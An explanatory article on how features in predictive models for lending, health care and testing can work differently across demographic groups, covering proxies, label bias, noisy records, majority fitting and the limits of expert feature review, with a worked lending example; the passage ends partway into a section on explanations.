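# Finding and removing model features that work differently across demographic groups

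## What does it mean for a feature to work differently across groups?

A predictive model is a rule for estimating something not yet known about a person. Lenders use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, employers to rank job applicants, hospitals to identify patients who need extra care, and public agencies to decide which cases to look at first. The model takes facts about the person, called features, and turns them into a score or a yes-or-no prediction. Usually a computer works out the rule from past cases, and the builders choose features that are plausibly related to the outcome and predicted it well in those cases.

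A feature can meet both conditions and still behave differently across groups of people. It may be common among men and rare among women, or predict repayment in one ethnic group but not in another. Sometimes it lets a model infer a person's race or age even though the builders deliberately left both out. Most models apply the same rule to everyone, so these differences can cause errors that mainly affect one group. Psychologists who design tests, credit regulators, lawyers and computer scientists have all studied the problem, often under different names.

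### Features, labels and proxies

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) explains the parts of a model using the example of a parole board that wants to release prisoners who will not reoffend. The board's actuary collects records of earlier parolees. The features in each record are the parolee's age, education and past arrests. A feature is usable only if the board can know its value before it decides. Each record also has a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, which here is whether a court convicted the parolee again within five years. A learning algorithm finds patterns in the records that connect features to labels, and produces a model that predicts a new prisoner's label from the features alone. Every feature here is a named column in a table. Models that read text or images form their own unnamed features, but the same questions apply to those features.

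A label can be wrong. Some parolees reoffend and are never caught, and courts convict others who are innocent. When such errors affect one group more than another, the data have label bias, and a model trained on those labels learns the errors. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) cites crime data, since police tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, and medical data, where patients with poor access to care go undiagnosed.

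A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that the law restricts people from using to make decisions. Few researchers think it is enough to leave protected attributes out of a model, an approach called blindness or fairness through unawareness, because other features carry the same information. The name on a résumé usually reveals the applicant's sex, and a browsing history can too, even if no single page visit would. A feature or set of features that carries information about a protected attribute is a proxy for it, and its proxy capacity is how well the attribute can be recovered from it.

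Proxy capacity comes in degrees and can be very uneven. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts and colleagues (2024) found that a data column giving each person's relationship to the householder has a strong proxy capacity for sex, because its entries include "husband" and "wife". They also point out that a proxy need not work for a whole group. Attendance at a girls' school, for example, identifies only the women who went to one.

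Some authors use a stricter definition. *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) looked for items in credit records that predict repayment wholly or partly because they stand in for group membership. An item that predicts repayment only for this reason would not predict it among people of the same group. Many features with high proxy capacity would not meet this definition, because they reveal the group and also predict the outcome within it.

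### What makes a feature look sound

A feature is functionally sound here if it has a plausible link to the outcome and predicts it in the population as a whole. For example, account history could plausibly predict repayment because someone who has kept bank accounts open for many years has had to manage them. A lender can check its records to see whether account history does predict repayment.

Bank regulators in the United States recommend much the same two checks for whole models. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in April 2026, describes a check of "conceptual soundness", in which reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. It also describes outcomes analysis, in which they compare the model's outputs with what actually happened. The guidance is not binding and contains no recommendation to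 repeat either check separately for each demographic group. A feature can do well on both checks and still be worthless for a sizeable minority.

### A constructed example

In this hypothetical example, a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers, 800 from group A and 200 from group B, and is considering "long account history" as a feature.

| | Has long account history | Lacks it | Whole group |
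|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, people | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Group A, repaid | 540 (90%) | 120 (60%) | 660 (82.5%) |
| Group B, people | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Group B, repaid | 40 (80%) | 120 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Everyone, people | 650 | 350 | 1,000 |
| Everyone, repaid | 580 (89%) | 240 (69%) | 820 (82%) |

Account history helps the lender predict repayment in group A but not in group B, where the repayment rate is 80% with or without a long history. The last two rows hide this difference because they combine the groups. In those rows, people with a long history repaid 89% of the time and people without one 69% of the time. This gap of about 20 points comes from group A, which supplies 600 of the 650 people with a long history. A reviewer who looked only at the combined rows would see a strong feature with a plausible explanation.

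The AUC, a common measure of predictive strength, shows the same pattern. It is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case (here, someone who repaid) above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Account history alone has an AUC of 0.66 overall, 0.69 in group A and exactly 0.50 in group B.

Now suppose the lender approves only people with a long history. It accepts 75% of group A and 25% of group B. The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group, so here it is 25/75, or 0.33. The rule also accepts 540 of the 660 good payers in group A (82%) but only 40 of the 160 in group B (25%). The lender turns away 120 people in group B who would have repaid, and it gains no accuracy there, because the people it accepts from group B repay at the same rate as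 those it refuses. A difference in creditworthiness can't explain the result, because the two groups repay at nearly the same rate overall, 82.5% and 80%.

Lawyers distinguish two complaints that someone in group B might bring. Disparate treatment means deciding based on a protected attribute or a stand-in for it. Disparate impact means applying a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages one group without adequate justification. The invented lender never looks at group membership, so the natural complaint is disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped that theory from its US credit rules in April 2026, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. A disparate treatment complaint would have to show that account history served as a stand-in for the group. Account history does carry some information about group membership, since the chance that a borrower belongs to group B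 rises from 20% to 43% once the lender knows that the borrower lacks a long history.

### Four ways in which a feature can differ

A feature can differ between groups in its distribution, its relation to the outcome, how accurately it was recorded, and how the model uses it. These differences often occur together, as in the invented example, but they need different evidence and repairs.

A difference in distribution is the easiest to see. Three quarters of group A have a long account history, compared with a quarter of group B. Real credit data contain a similar pattern by age, because a 22-year-old has had little time to build up a history. The Federal Reserve found in a 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring that most of the credit characteristics highly correlated with age measure the length of a person's credit history. Avery and colleagues later examined 312 credit characteristics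 and found correlations with age as high as 0.4, stronger than any characteristic's correlation with repayment. Correlations with race were much weaker. Few were above 0.05, though some measures of past payment came close to 0.1 for Black borrowers.

A difference in distribution is enough to produce unequal approval rates, even if the feature predicts equally well for everybody. If the only change to the invented example is that group B also repays at 90% with a long history and 60% without, the adverse impact ratio is still 0.33. But group B's overall repayment rate falls to 67.5%, and the people the lender refuses are now worse risks than the people it accepts. Approval rates alone are not enough to distinguish this lender from the original one.

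The original lender's problem is that a feature relates to the outcome differently in different groups. This is usually called differential prediction, and the term applies to scores as well as features. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gave a well-known example in a 2015 interview, and *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) works through it in terms of features. Suppose teachers steer bright students in the majority towards finance and bright students in a small minority towards mathematics. Looking for finance majors will find most of the bright students, because the minority is small. Studying finance is therefore a good predictor in the whole population but useless in the minority, where studying mathematics predicts brightness instead. As Chang and colleagues say, selecting finance majors is unfair to the bright minority students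 and also does a poor job of finding them.

Inaccurate recording is harder to spot, because a badly recorded feature looks like any other column of numbers. For example, some recent immigrants to the United States borrowed and repaid for years before they moved, but American credit bureaus have no record of those accounts, so their files resemble those of much younger people. Avery and colleagues report that foreign-born people tend to repay better than native-born people with identical credit scores, as one would expect if the files leave out part of a good history. The true length of someone's borrowing history might predict repayment equally well for both groups, even though the recorded length does not. In the data alone, this recording problem can look the same as a real difference in how the feature relates to the outcome. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the records were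 made, and it matters because better records would help only if the records are at fault. To supply the missing records, Avery and colleagues suggest gathering credit histories from immigrants' home countries.

The remaining difference is in the model, not the data. Tschantz distinguishes the claim that zip code is a proxy for race in lending from the claim that a particular scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race. The first is about zip code's capacity to stand in for race, which a statistician could check without seeing a model. The second is about use, meaning that the zip code helps determine the score. Even a feature with a great deal of capacity does no harm in a model that ignores it.

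A flexible model may also rely heavily on a feature for some people and hardly at all for others, depending on their other features. Chang and colleagues measure this with the feature importance disparity, which is the size of the difference between a feature's importance in a subgroup and its importance in the whole dataset. They tested it on a model that predicts reoffending within two years, using the COMPAS data, a set of records of American criminal defendants that fairness researchers often use. The number of prior offences mattered substantially more to the model's predictions for one subgroup, which made up about 9% of the training data and consisted largely of Native American and African American men.

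That finding is only a reason to investigate. Chang and colleagues say that a disparity in importance does not guarantee unfair results, and in this case the model's accuracy was only about one percentage point lower in the subgroup than overall. There are also several ways to calculate importance, and they often give different results. Using a feature equally across groups doesn't prove fairness either. The invented lender refuses group B's good payers because it uses account history in exactly the same way for every applicant.

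### Why correlation with a group does not condemn a feature

Disqualifying every feature that has any link with a protected attribute would leave few features. Tschantz warns that association can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and flag many features that are only weakly linked to the group. Credit scores are the standard example of a strongly linked feature that lenders still accept. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, notes in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) that scores clearly differ between demographic groups, yet practitioners agree that they pose no risk of disparate treatment.

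Average credit scores differ by a large amount across racial and ethnic groups. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. In 2020, the average score was 745 for Asian people, 719 for White people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people. Whether this makes the scores biased against Black borrowers depends on which comparison is used.

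One standard, calibration, compares people with the same score. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black individuals fell seriously behind on a debt in the following four years, against 47% of White individuals. By this standard, the scores understate the difference in risk between the groups. Another standard, balance, compares people who turned out equally reliable. Among people who had no serious delinquency in the next four years, Black individuals had scores 71 points lower on average than White individuals. Even among people without a single late payment between 1997 and 2020, the gap was about 13 points. So Black borrowers who will repay have lower scores on average than White borrowers who will repay, although the scores are, if anything, too high for Black borrowers as a group.

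No cleverer scoring formula can remove both gaps while the groups repay at different rates, a result that Bakker and colleagues take from work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. The reasoning is short. Let the score be a predicted chance of repaying, and let p be the share of a group that does repay. If the score is calibrated within the group, the group's average score must equal p. Write m₁ for the average score of the people who repay and m₀ for the average score of those who do not. Then

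p = p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀, which is the same as p·(1 − m₁) = (1 − p)·m₀.

Balance requires m₁ and m₀ to be the same in both groups. But if p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when m₁ is 1 and m₀ is 0, which means the score predicts every case correctly. No real score does this, so m₁, m₀ or both must differ between the groups.

So a gap in scores alone does not show whether a feature misjudges one group or the groups really differ in repayment, whatever the causes of that difference. Avery and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by building their own scoring model and re-estimating it in ways that removed the influence of race. The average scores of racial groups moved by less than 0.2 on a scale of 100, so the items in the model were not predicting repayment merely by standing in for race. This suggests that deleting items from the score because they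 correlate with race would discard information about repayment within every group. The result does not show that the difference in repayment is fair, and the model only imitated commercial practice.

The invented lender's two groups repay at almost the same rate, so the difference in repayment rates accounts for very little of the gap between their good payers. That gap, 82% against 25%, comes from the feature.

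A feature can also work differently across groups without being correlated with group membership. Suppose that 150 of the 200 people in group B had a long account history, the same share as in group A, and that people in group B still repaid 80% of the time with or without one. Account history would then be uncorrelated with group membership, and the adverse impact ratio would be 1. But the people the lender refused in group A would have repaid 60% of the time, while those it refused in group B would have repaid 80% of the time, as often as the people it accepted in that group.

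## How does a sensible feature come to treat groups differently?

Some differences arise before anyone builds a model, because clinics, lenders and public agencies know more about some people than about others. Builders add others when they choose a label, or when they fit one model to groups that need separate models. The clearest measurements come from health care and consumer credit.

### Unequal recording

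A family history of colorectal cancer is a risk factor for the disease, so screening tools ask about it. The answer depends on whether a clinician asks and whether the patient knows. Earlier studies found that White patients know more about their family history of cancer and that clinicians document it better for them. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, examined how this affects a risk model. They used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 from the Southern Community Cohort Study, which recruited mainly through community health centres in twelve southern and south-eastern US states. About 69% of the participants were Black and the rest were White, and none had a history of colorectal cancer at the start.

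Black participants reported a family history less often than White participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often answered that they did not know (7.2% against 4.4%). Yet a slightly larger share of them developed the cancer over the next ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). After adjusting for age, a reported history multiplied the estimated odds of cancer by 1.74 among White participants but by 0.98 among Black participants, so it carried no information about risk for Black participants.

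A race-blind model has to use the same multiplier for family history for everyone. The multiplier was 1.26, which was too low for White participants and too high for Black participants, though the model still underestimated Black participants' risk overall. The researchers built a second model that included race and let the weight on family history vary by race. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Part of that rise comes from the race term, because among participants with no reported family history, the odds of cancer were 1.38 times as high for Black participants as for White participants. The AUC for Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611.

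Missing histories are probably only part of the explanation. Suppose that 12% of Black participants really had a family history, that it multiplied their risk by 1.8, and that only half of them reported it. About 6% of the people without a reported history would then have an unreported one, which would raise their average risk by only 5%. A reported history would still multiply risk by about 1.7. For the multiplier to be close to 1, many reported histories would also have to be wrong, or family history would have to predict less for some other reason. Chance may also play a part, since the data are compatible with a true multiplier of up to 1.29. But the difference between the groups persisted when the researchers coded family history in other ways and when they adjusted for education, income and insurance.

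Language may matter as well as race. In *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation* (2025), software that searches medical records for patients who may need a genetic evaluation for hereditary cancer flagged 10.6% of patients who preferred English and 4.7% of those who preferred Spanish. The rates for Black and White patients were almost the same, at 10.0% and 10.3%. These rates alone don't show whether the difference by language comes from less complete records or a real difference in family risk.

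Instruments can also be less accurate for one group. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen through the skin, and *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) cites evidence that they miss low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. Any model that uses the reading will carry the same error. A group's data may be worse in some columns but not others. *Patterns of Care and Data Quality in a National Registry* reports that in a national registry of Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer, Black patients had 1.69 times the odds of having no recorded cancer stage, but the registry recorded their tumour size slightly more often.

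### Unequal access

A clinic cannot record a diagnosis for someone who never comes in. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) studied 134,513 participants in All of Us, a US research programme that links surveys to medical records. More than half had delayed care or had trouble paying for it in the previous year, and these people were more likely to be young, female, Black or Hispanic. The study compared the illnesses participants reported with those in their records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the records omitted the diagnosis significantly more often for people with poor access. Among people who reported hypertension, for example, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with poor access and 41% of the rest.

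The researchers then trained a model on the medical records to predict new diagnoses of type 2 diabetes over two years. It caught 66% of new cases among people with good access, 57% among people who had delayed care and 58% among people who had trouble paying. When they added self-reported conditions as features, the figure for people who had trouble paying rose to 69%. This suggests that the missing diagnoses caused much of the gap. There were only about 300 new cases among 52,046 people, so the gap represents a few dozen patients at most and its exact size is uncertain. Like the features, the label misses undiagnosed disease, so a person with undiagnosed diabetes counts as healthy.

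Even a perfectly recorded feature can mean different things for different groups if their access to care differs. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with equally urgent conditions. A model that treats ambulance arrival as a sign of severity could therefore underestimate how severe some Black patients' conditions are.

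### When cost stands in for need

The best-known example of unequal access involves the label. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and health systems used the prediction as a measure of need. The researchers obtained the scores, costs and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

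The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. All of the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to patients' distrust and doctors' behaviour. Low spending in one year therefore predicts low spending in the next for both groups, but the same spending goes with more illness among Black patients.

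To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three models in the same way on different labels. The table describes the top 3% of patients under each model.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
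| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The model then predicted costs less accurately, which matters only if the programme exists to find expensive patients. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Using the same features with a label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

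Later researchers have used the case to test methods for choosing labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applied a diagnostic to a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients and found a difference between Black and White patients when the label was cost, but no significant difference when the label was chronic conditions.

Much of American health finance still uses cost as the label. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, adjusts its payments to private plans based on predicted costs. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* (2026) compares the current formula with a more accurate model called Franklin. The current formula puts 10.1% of Black and 12.2% of Hispanic beneficiaries in the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs. Franklin puts 15.8% and 22.9% there,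 close to the true shares of 16.0% and 23.1%. If some of these people cost little because they struggle to get care, a more accurate cost model would make the payments reflect that more closely. The plans account for more than $450 billion a year, and Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) presents two algorithms intended to make that spending fairer.

### Noise that is the same for everyone

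Errors that are equally large for everybody can still produce unequal predictions, so better records for one group would not close every gap. Khani and Liang (2019) proved this for linear regression in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*. Let z be the quantity that matters, such as a student's knowledge, and suppose the outcome y equals z. The model has only a noisy measurement x = z + u, such as an exam score, where u is a random error with mean zero and the same spread for every student.

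A very high score is likely to include some good luck, and a very low one some bad luck. The best linear prediction therefore pulls every score towards the average of the whole population. The slope of the prediction is

Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u)),

which is less than 1 whenever there is noise.

In Khani and Liang's example, one group has an average z of 1 and a variance of 0.5. A second group, half as large, has an average of 4 and a variance of 1. Across both groups, z has an average of 2 and a variance of 8/3. If the noise has a variance of 1, the slope is 8/11 and the prediction is 6/11 + (8/11)x. The average prediction is 3.45 for the higher group, whose true average is 4, and 1.27 for the lower group, whose true average is 1. More data would not help, because this is already the best line.

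The noise in this example makes the lower group look better than it is, so equal noise does not always hurt the group that is worse off. The gap between the groups' average errors is the noise's share of the total variance (3/11) times the difference between their averages (3), or about 0.82. The gap in squared error also depends on the groups' variances and sizes.

Giving the model each person's group removes the gap in average error, but the model then pulls each score towards the average of the person's own group. As a result, two students with identical knowledge get predictions that differ by 1.8 on average if they belong to different groups. Khani and Liang also added noise to real datasets. The gap between the groups' average errors grew in data on crime rates in US communities, where the groups had very different averages, but not between male and female law students, whose averages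 were similar.

### Thin credit files

Credit scores can be noisier for some groups than for others. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit records of 50 million Americans and estimated from names and addresses who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, ranked mortgage applicants by later default. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the researchers counted serious delinquency on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

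Much of the AUC gap between groups comes from what the files contain. The AUC was 0.72 among people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 among people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Later defaults were also harder to predict for people with a serious past default, which minority applicants were about twice as likely to have. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine kinds of file, by thickness, past defaults and whether the file included a mortgage. They then calculated how large the gap would be if the groups differed only in their mix of files. By this estimate, which they call back-of-the-envelope, the mix accounted for 46% to 53% of the gap, depending on the group.

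The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. One possible reason is that minority and low-income workers have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to predict. Another is that some lenders, such as payday lenders, do not report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan data did not narrow the gap.

People with thin files can also get stuck with them, since someone who cannot get credit cannot build a record. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups cut disparities in approval rates by up to half.

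### One model for two groups

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides a group's prediction error into noise, variance and bias. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features, and thin credit files increase it. Variance is the error from training on a limited sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias, in this technical sense, is the error that remains because the chosen kind of model cannot fit the group well. Majority fitting is a case of bias in which the best model differs between groups and a single model follows the larger one.

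For the invented lender in the previous section, the best weight on a long account history is 30 percentage points in group A, where it predicts repayment, and zero in group B, where it does not. A single model that minimises total squared error across both groups gives it a weight of just over 20 points, which is closer to group A's best weight because group A is four times as large. With the same repayment rates, the weight would fall to 12.5 points if the groups were the same size, and to about 6 if group B were four times as large as group A.

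With the original sizes, the model predicts the combined repayment rate of 69% for anyone without a long history, which is too high for group A and too low for group B. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would give the same prediction.

A model can also treat groups differently when they are the same size. *Unfair AI* (Haider, Clifton and Zhou, 2022) simulated college admissions with two groups of equal size, correct labels and the same share of qualified applicants. Test scores identified the qualified applicants in one group, and grades identified them less precisely in the other. When a quarter of each group was qualified, a standard classifier that wasn't given group membership admitted 21.1% of the test-score group and 15.4% of the grades group. When three quarters were qualified, it admitted more of the grades group (85.6% against 78.3%), including 61% of that group's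 unqualified applicants.

The classifier gives grades less weight because they are noisier, so its predictions for the grades group cluster closer to the middle. As a result, few members of that group pass a high threshold and many pass a low one. When Haider and colleagues made the two features equally precise, the difference almost vanished. The size of the effect also depends on the method. When a quarter of applicants were qualified, a decision tree admitted 21.7% of each group, though it still admitted more unqualified applicants from the grades group. The gaps in accuracy and admission rates also shrank in simulations with more features.

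Evidence of majority fitting in real lending is weaker than the examples suggest. Blattner and Nelson tested for it by training models to predict default on 364,979 mortgage applicants, 22.9% of them from minorities. They fitted a separate model to each group and, in another test, reweighted the data so that both groups counted equally. Neither changed the accuracy gap much. The separate models relied on similar variables in similar ways, so the relationship between credit history and default seems to be much the same in both groups. This is good evidence that the lower accuracy of credit scores for minority applicants comes mainly from the data.

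Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, examined 2.07 million US mortgage applications from 2018. Lenders denied Hispanic and Latino applicants more often overall, but among applicants with debt-to-income ratios above 80%, they denied 75% of Hispanic and Latino applicants and 80% of the others. A single model for all applicants could miss this reversal because Hispanic and Latino applicants made up only 7.2% of the data. However, the labels are lenders' decisions, which may have depended on facts missing from the data, so the reversal doesn't necessarily mean that debt predicts repayment differently between the groups.

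Medical models fitted to an average can have similar problems. Researchers calibrated SCORE2, a European model of ten-year heart risk, to the average risk in each of four regions. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) reports that Dutch studies later found it performs worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. The review attributes such gaps to several sources, including the data and wider social inequality, so fitting the majority is at most one cause.

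### Where people live

Residential segregation is a large part of why features can reveal race to a model that leaves it out. If the invented lender's 200 borrowers in group B were spread evenly across the city, they would make up 20% of borrowers in every postcode, and a borrower's postcode would reveal nothing about group membership. Now suppose that 160 of them live in two postcodes where the lender has 200 borrowers in total. A borrower from those postcodes has an 80% chance of belonging to group B, and a borrower from anywhere else has a 5% chance. Any feature that varies by area, such as house prices or the distance to a bank branch, can carry some of the same information.

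Researchers use this pattern to check a model for fairness when they have no demographic records. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) audits a model that predicts people's movements in Texas. It uses census figures for each person's home zip code area to assign them a probability of belonging to each of four racial and ethnic groups. Blattner and Nelson combined each person's first name and surname with the make-up of their census block, which is much smaller than a zip code area.

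A predictive model can pick up group membership from other features without anyone intending it. Tenev added artificial bias against Hispanic and Latino applicants to real mortgage decisions, then trained a model on the altered decisions without giving it ethnicity. The model still reproduced the bias because the remaining features carried enough information about who was Hispanic or Latino.

Location can also carry bias from lenders' decisions about whole neighbourhoods. In redlining, a lender avoids an area because of the race or ethnicity of its residents. Its records may show that it treated Black and White applicants from the same street alike, even though race determined which streets it avoided. A model trained on those records would learn to treat the location itself as a reason to refuse a loan.

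## Why do expert reviewers miss these features?

Organisations often ask experts to review a model's features before the model is used. In lending, Sharma writes, reviewers combine their own judgement of each variable with statistical checks of their choosing. A reviewer could easily approve account history or a family history of cancer, since each has a sensible link to the outcome being predicted. The best evidence on how well such reviews work comes from educational testing, where researchers have compared expert judgement with statistics for decades.

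A test question, or item, plays much the same part in a test as a feature does in a model. The examinee's answer is an input, and the score is an estimate of ability. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) when people of equal ability from different groups have unequal chances of answering it correctly. Statisticians look for DIF by comparing examinees from two groups who have similar total scores. Test developers also ask panels of reviewers to read the items and mark any that seem unfair. Researchers can then compare the items flagged by the two methods.

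### Comparing reviewers with statistics

In *Flip it*, Koskey, May and colleagues (2023) compared expert review with statistics for 30 mathematics problems written for American students in grades 6 to 8. Before any students tried the problems, expert panels agreed that 15 of them contained a possible source of bias, and the writers revised those. The researchers then tested all 30 for differential item functioning (DIF) between suburban students and students from urban or rural areas. They found it in six of the 15 revised problems and in five of the 15 that the panels had passed.

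One of the revised problems originally involved a restaurant tip. The panel thought that students whose families could not afford to eat out might not know what a tip was, so the writers changed the tip to a coupon and the restaurant to a store. The revised problem still favoured suburban students. The comparison is imperfect because the revisions may have removed DIF from other problems, and the panels had raised concerns about groups that the statistics did not compare. But the panels clearly missed the five problems that passed review and then showed DIF.

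Reviewers also struggle to explain DIF when they are told which questions have it. Hope, Adamson and colleagues (2018), in *Using differential item functioning to evaluate potential bias*, tested 2,773 questions from a UK postgraduate medical examination for DIF between men and women and between White and non-White candidates, using 13,694 sittings by UK graduates. Eight questions had medium or large DIF. The researchers showed these to ten clinicians who had worked on postgraduate examinations, including men and women, White and non-White doctors, and doctors trained in the UK and abroad. The clinicians knew that each question had DIF but not which group it favoured. None of them could suggest a convincing explanation for any of the eight.

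After a trial run of new items for the ACT, a large American college admissions test, a diverse panel of content experts reviews those with a DIF flag. Lin and Steedle report in *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* that these reviews, too, practically never find a reason for the flag. Some of the flagged mathematics items contain only numbers and symbols, so they have no story or setting that could favour anyone.

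Experts have sometimes done better, but their accuracy can vary from test to test. Dogan, Hambleton and colleagues (2018), in *The comparison of differential item functioning predicted through experts and statistical techniques*, asked subject experts to estimate how much DIF each item would show between male and female students. The estimates matched the statistical results for a social sciences test and partly matched them for a science test.

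### Reviewers look for offensive content

Expert reviewers miss these features partly because many reviews have a different purpose. Sensitivity reviewers look for content that might offend or upset people or repeat a stereotype. Grand, Golubovich and colleagues (2013), in *The detection and influence of problematic item content in ability tests*, examined whether such content also affects how people perform. Items with insensitive content did not show DIF between men and women, and including them did not make test takers react more negatively to the test. Test developers still have good reason to remove a demeaning question that everyone answers equally well, but a reviewer could find every offensive item and still miss most of the items with DIF.

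Reviewers are fairly good at finding flaws that are visible in the text. *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees* (Engelhard, 1999) describes how 39 working members of a review committee, after training, checked 75 items for cultural flaws, such as unfairly favouring one sex, and technical flaws, such as factual errors. Their judgements matched the researchers' classification 83% to 94% of the time and were more accurate on cultural flaws than on technical ones. The study measured accuracy against flaws that the researchers had defined in advance, not against examinees' answers, so reviewers could do very well and still fail to predict which items show DIF.

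A reviewer who checks model features for sensitive content would have a similar blind spot. They would probably question a column that records religion or surname, but not one that records account history, because it doesn't seem sensitive.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. *An Examination of Common Sensitivity Review Practices in Test Development* found only modest agreement among expert reviewers about which items were insensitive. Reviewers did not always receive training or adequate guidance, and the problems they encountered most often were subtle. Choosing reviewers from the affected group may not solve this. In a study of student reviewers, Grand and colleagues found that demographic background predicted review quality less well than other individual differences did.

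Even close agreement between reviewers does not show that they are right. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, Bejar asked four professional test developers with 3 to 20 years of experience to predict how difficult each item in a writing test would be and how well it would separate stronger students from weaker ones. They attended seven three-hour training sessions, where they discussed items and learned how students had done on them. In the final session their difficulty ratings were highly consistent, with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.91 on two sets of 50 items, partly because they discussed each item together and used the same table of past results. But their predictions were not accurate enough to replace a trial with real students, and they could not say what made some items harder than others.

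Bejar's experts only had to predict how students as a whole would do. Predicting DIF means judging how an item's difficulty differs between two groups of equally able people, which seems harder.

### The evidence is not in the feature itself

Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, suggest that reviewers also find so little because many of the words associated with DIF simply indicate which part of the curriculum an item tests. They trained language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 English and mathematics items for American schoolchildren, then measured how much each word contributed to the predictions. Words such as "summarize", "narrator" and "feelings" were associated with items that favoured girls, and "rounded", "number" and "growth" with items that favoured boys.

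Suppose a test contains a few writing items among many others, and girls tend to write better than boys with the same total score. The writing items will then show DIF in favour of girls, even if each one tests writing well. A reviewer who looks for a fault in one of these items won't find one, because the difference comes from the groups' skills and the mix of items in the rest of the test. This explanation fits the evidence but does not account for all DIF. The models explained about 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, but only 4% to 20% in comparisons by race, income, disability and language. The associations between particular words and DIF are also correlations, so removing a word might not remove the DIF.

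Reviewers of model features face the same difficulty. They cannot tell from a feature's name or definition whether it predicts the outcome equally well in two groups, because that depends on the groups' records. The invented lender's account history feature would pass a review because it is plausibly linked to repayment and predicts it across all borrowers combined, even though it is useless for predicting repayment in group B.

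Combined figures can also hide how a feature differs between groups. In the colorectal cancer data, family history looks like a modest risk factor in the combined figure. Only the separate figures show that it carried no information about risk for Black participants.

Reviewers who go through a list one feature at a time can also miss how strongly a combination of features indicates a borrower's group. Following Weerts and colleagues, Sharma distinguishes a simple proxy, a single feature linked to a protected attribute, from a complex proxy, a set of features jointly linked to it. Suppose that group B makes up 20% of the invented lender's borrowers, and that four features are each twice as common in group B as in group A. If a borrower has one of these features, the chance that the borrower belongs to group B rises from 20% to 33%. If the features are independent of each other within each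 group, the chance for a borrower who has all four is 80%. A reviewer who considers each feature separately might reasonably pass all four.

### Do explanations help people notice a proxy?

If reviewers cannot tell how a model uses a feature, an obvious remedy is to show them. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* with 350 people recruited online in the United States. Participants saw a model's prediction for each small-loan applicant and judged whether the applicant would repay on time.

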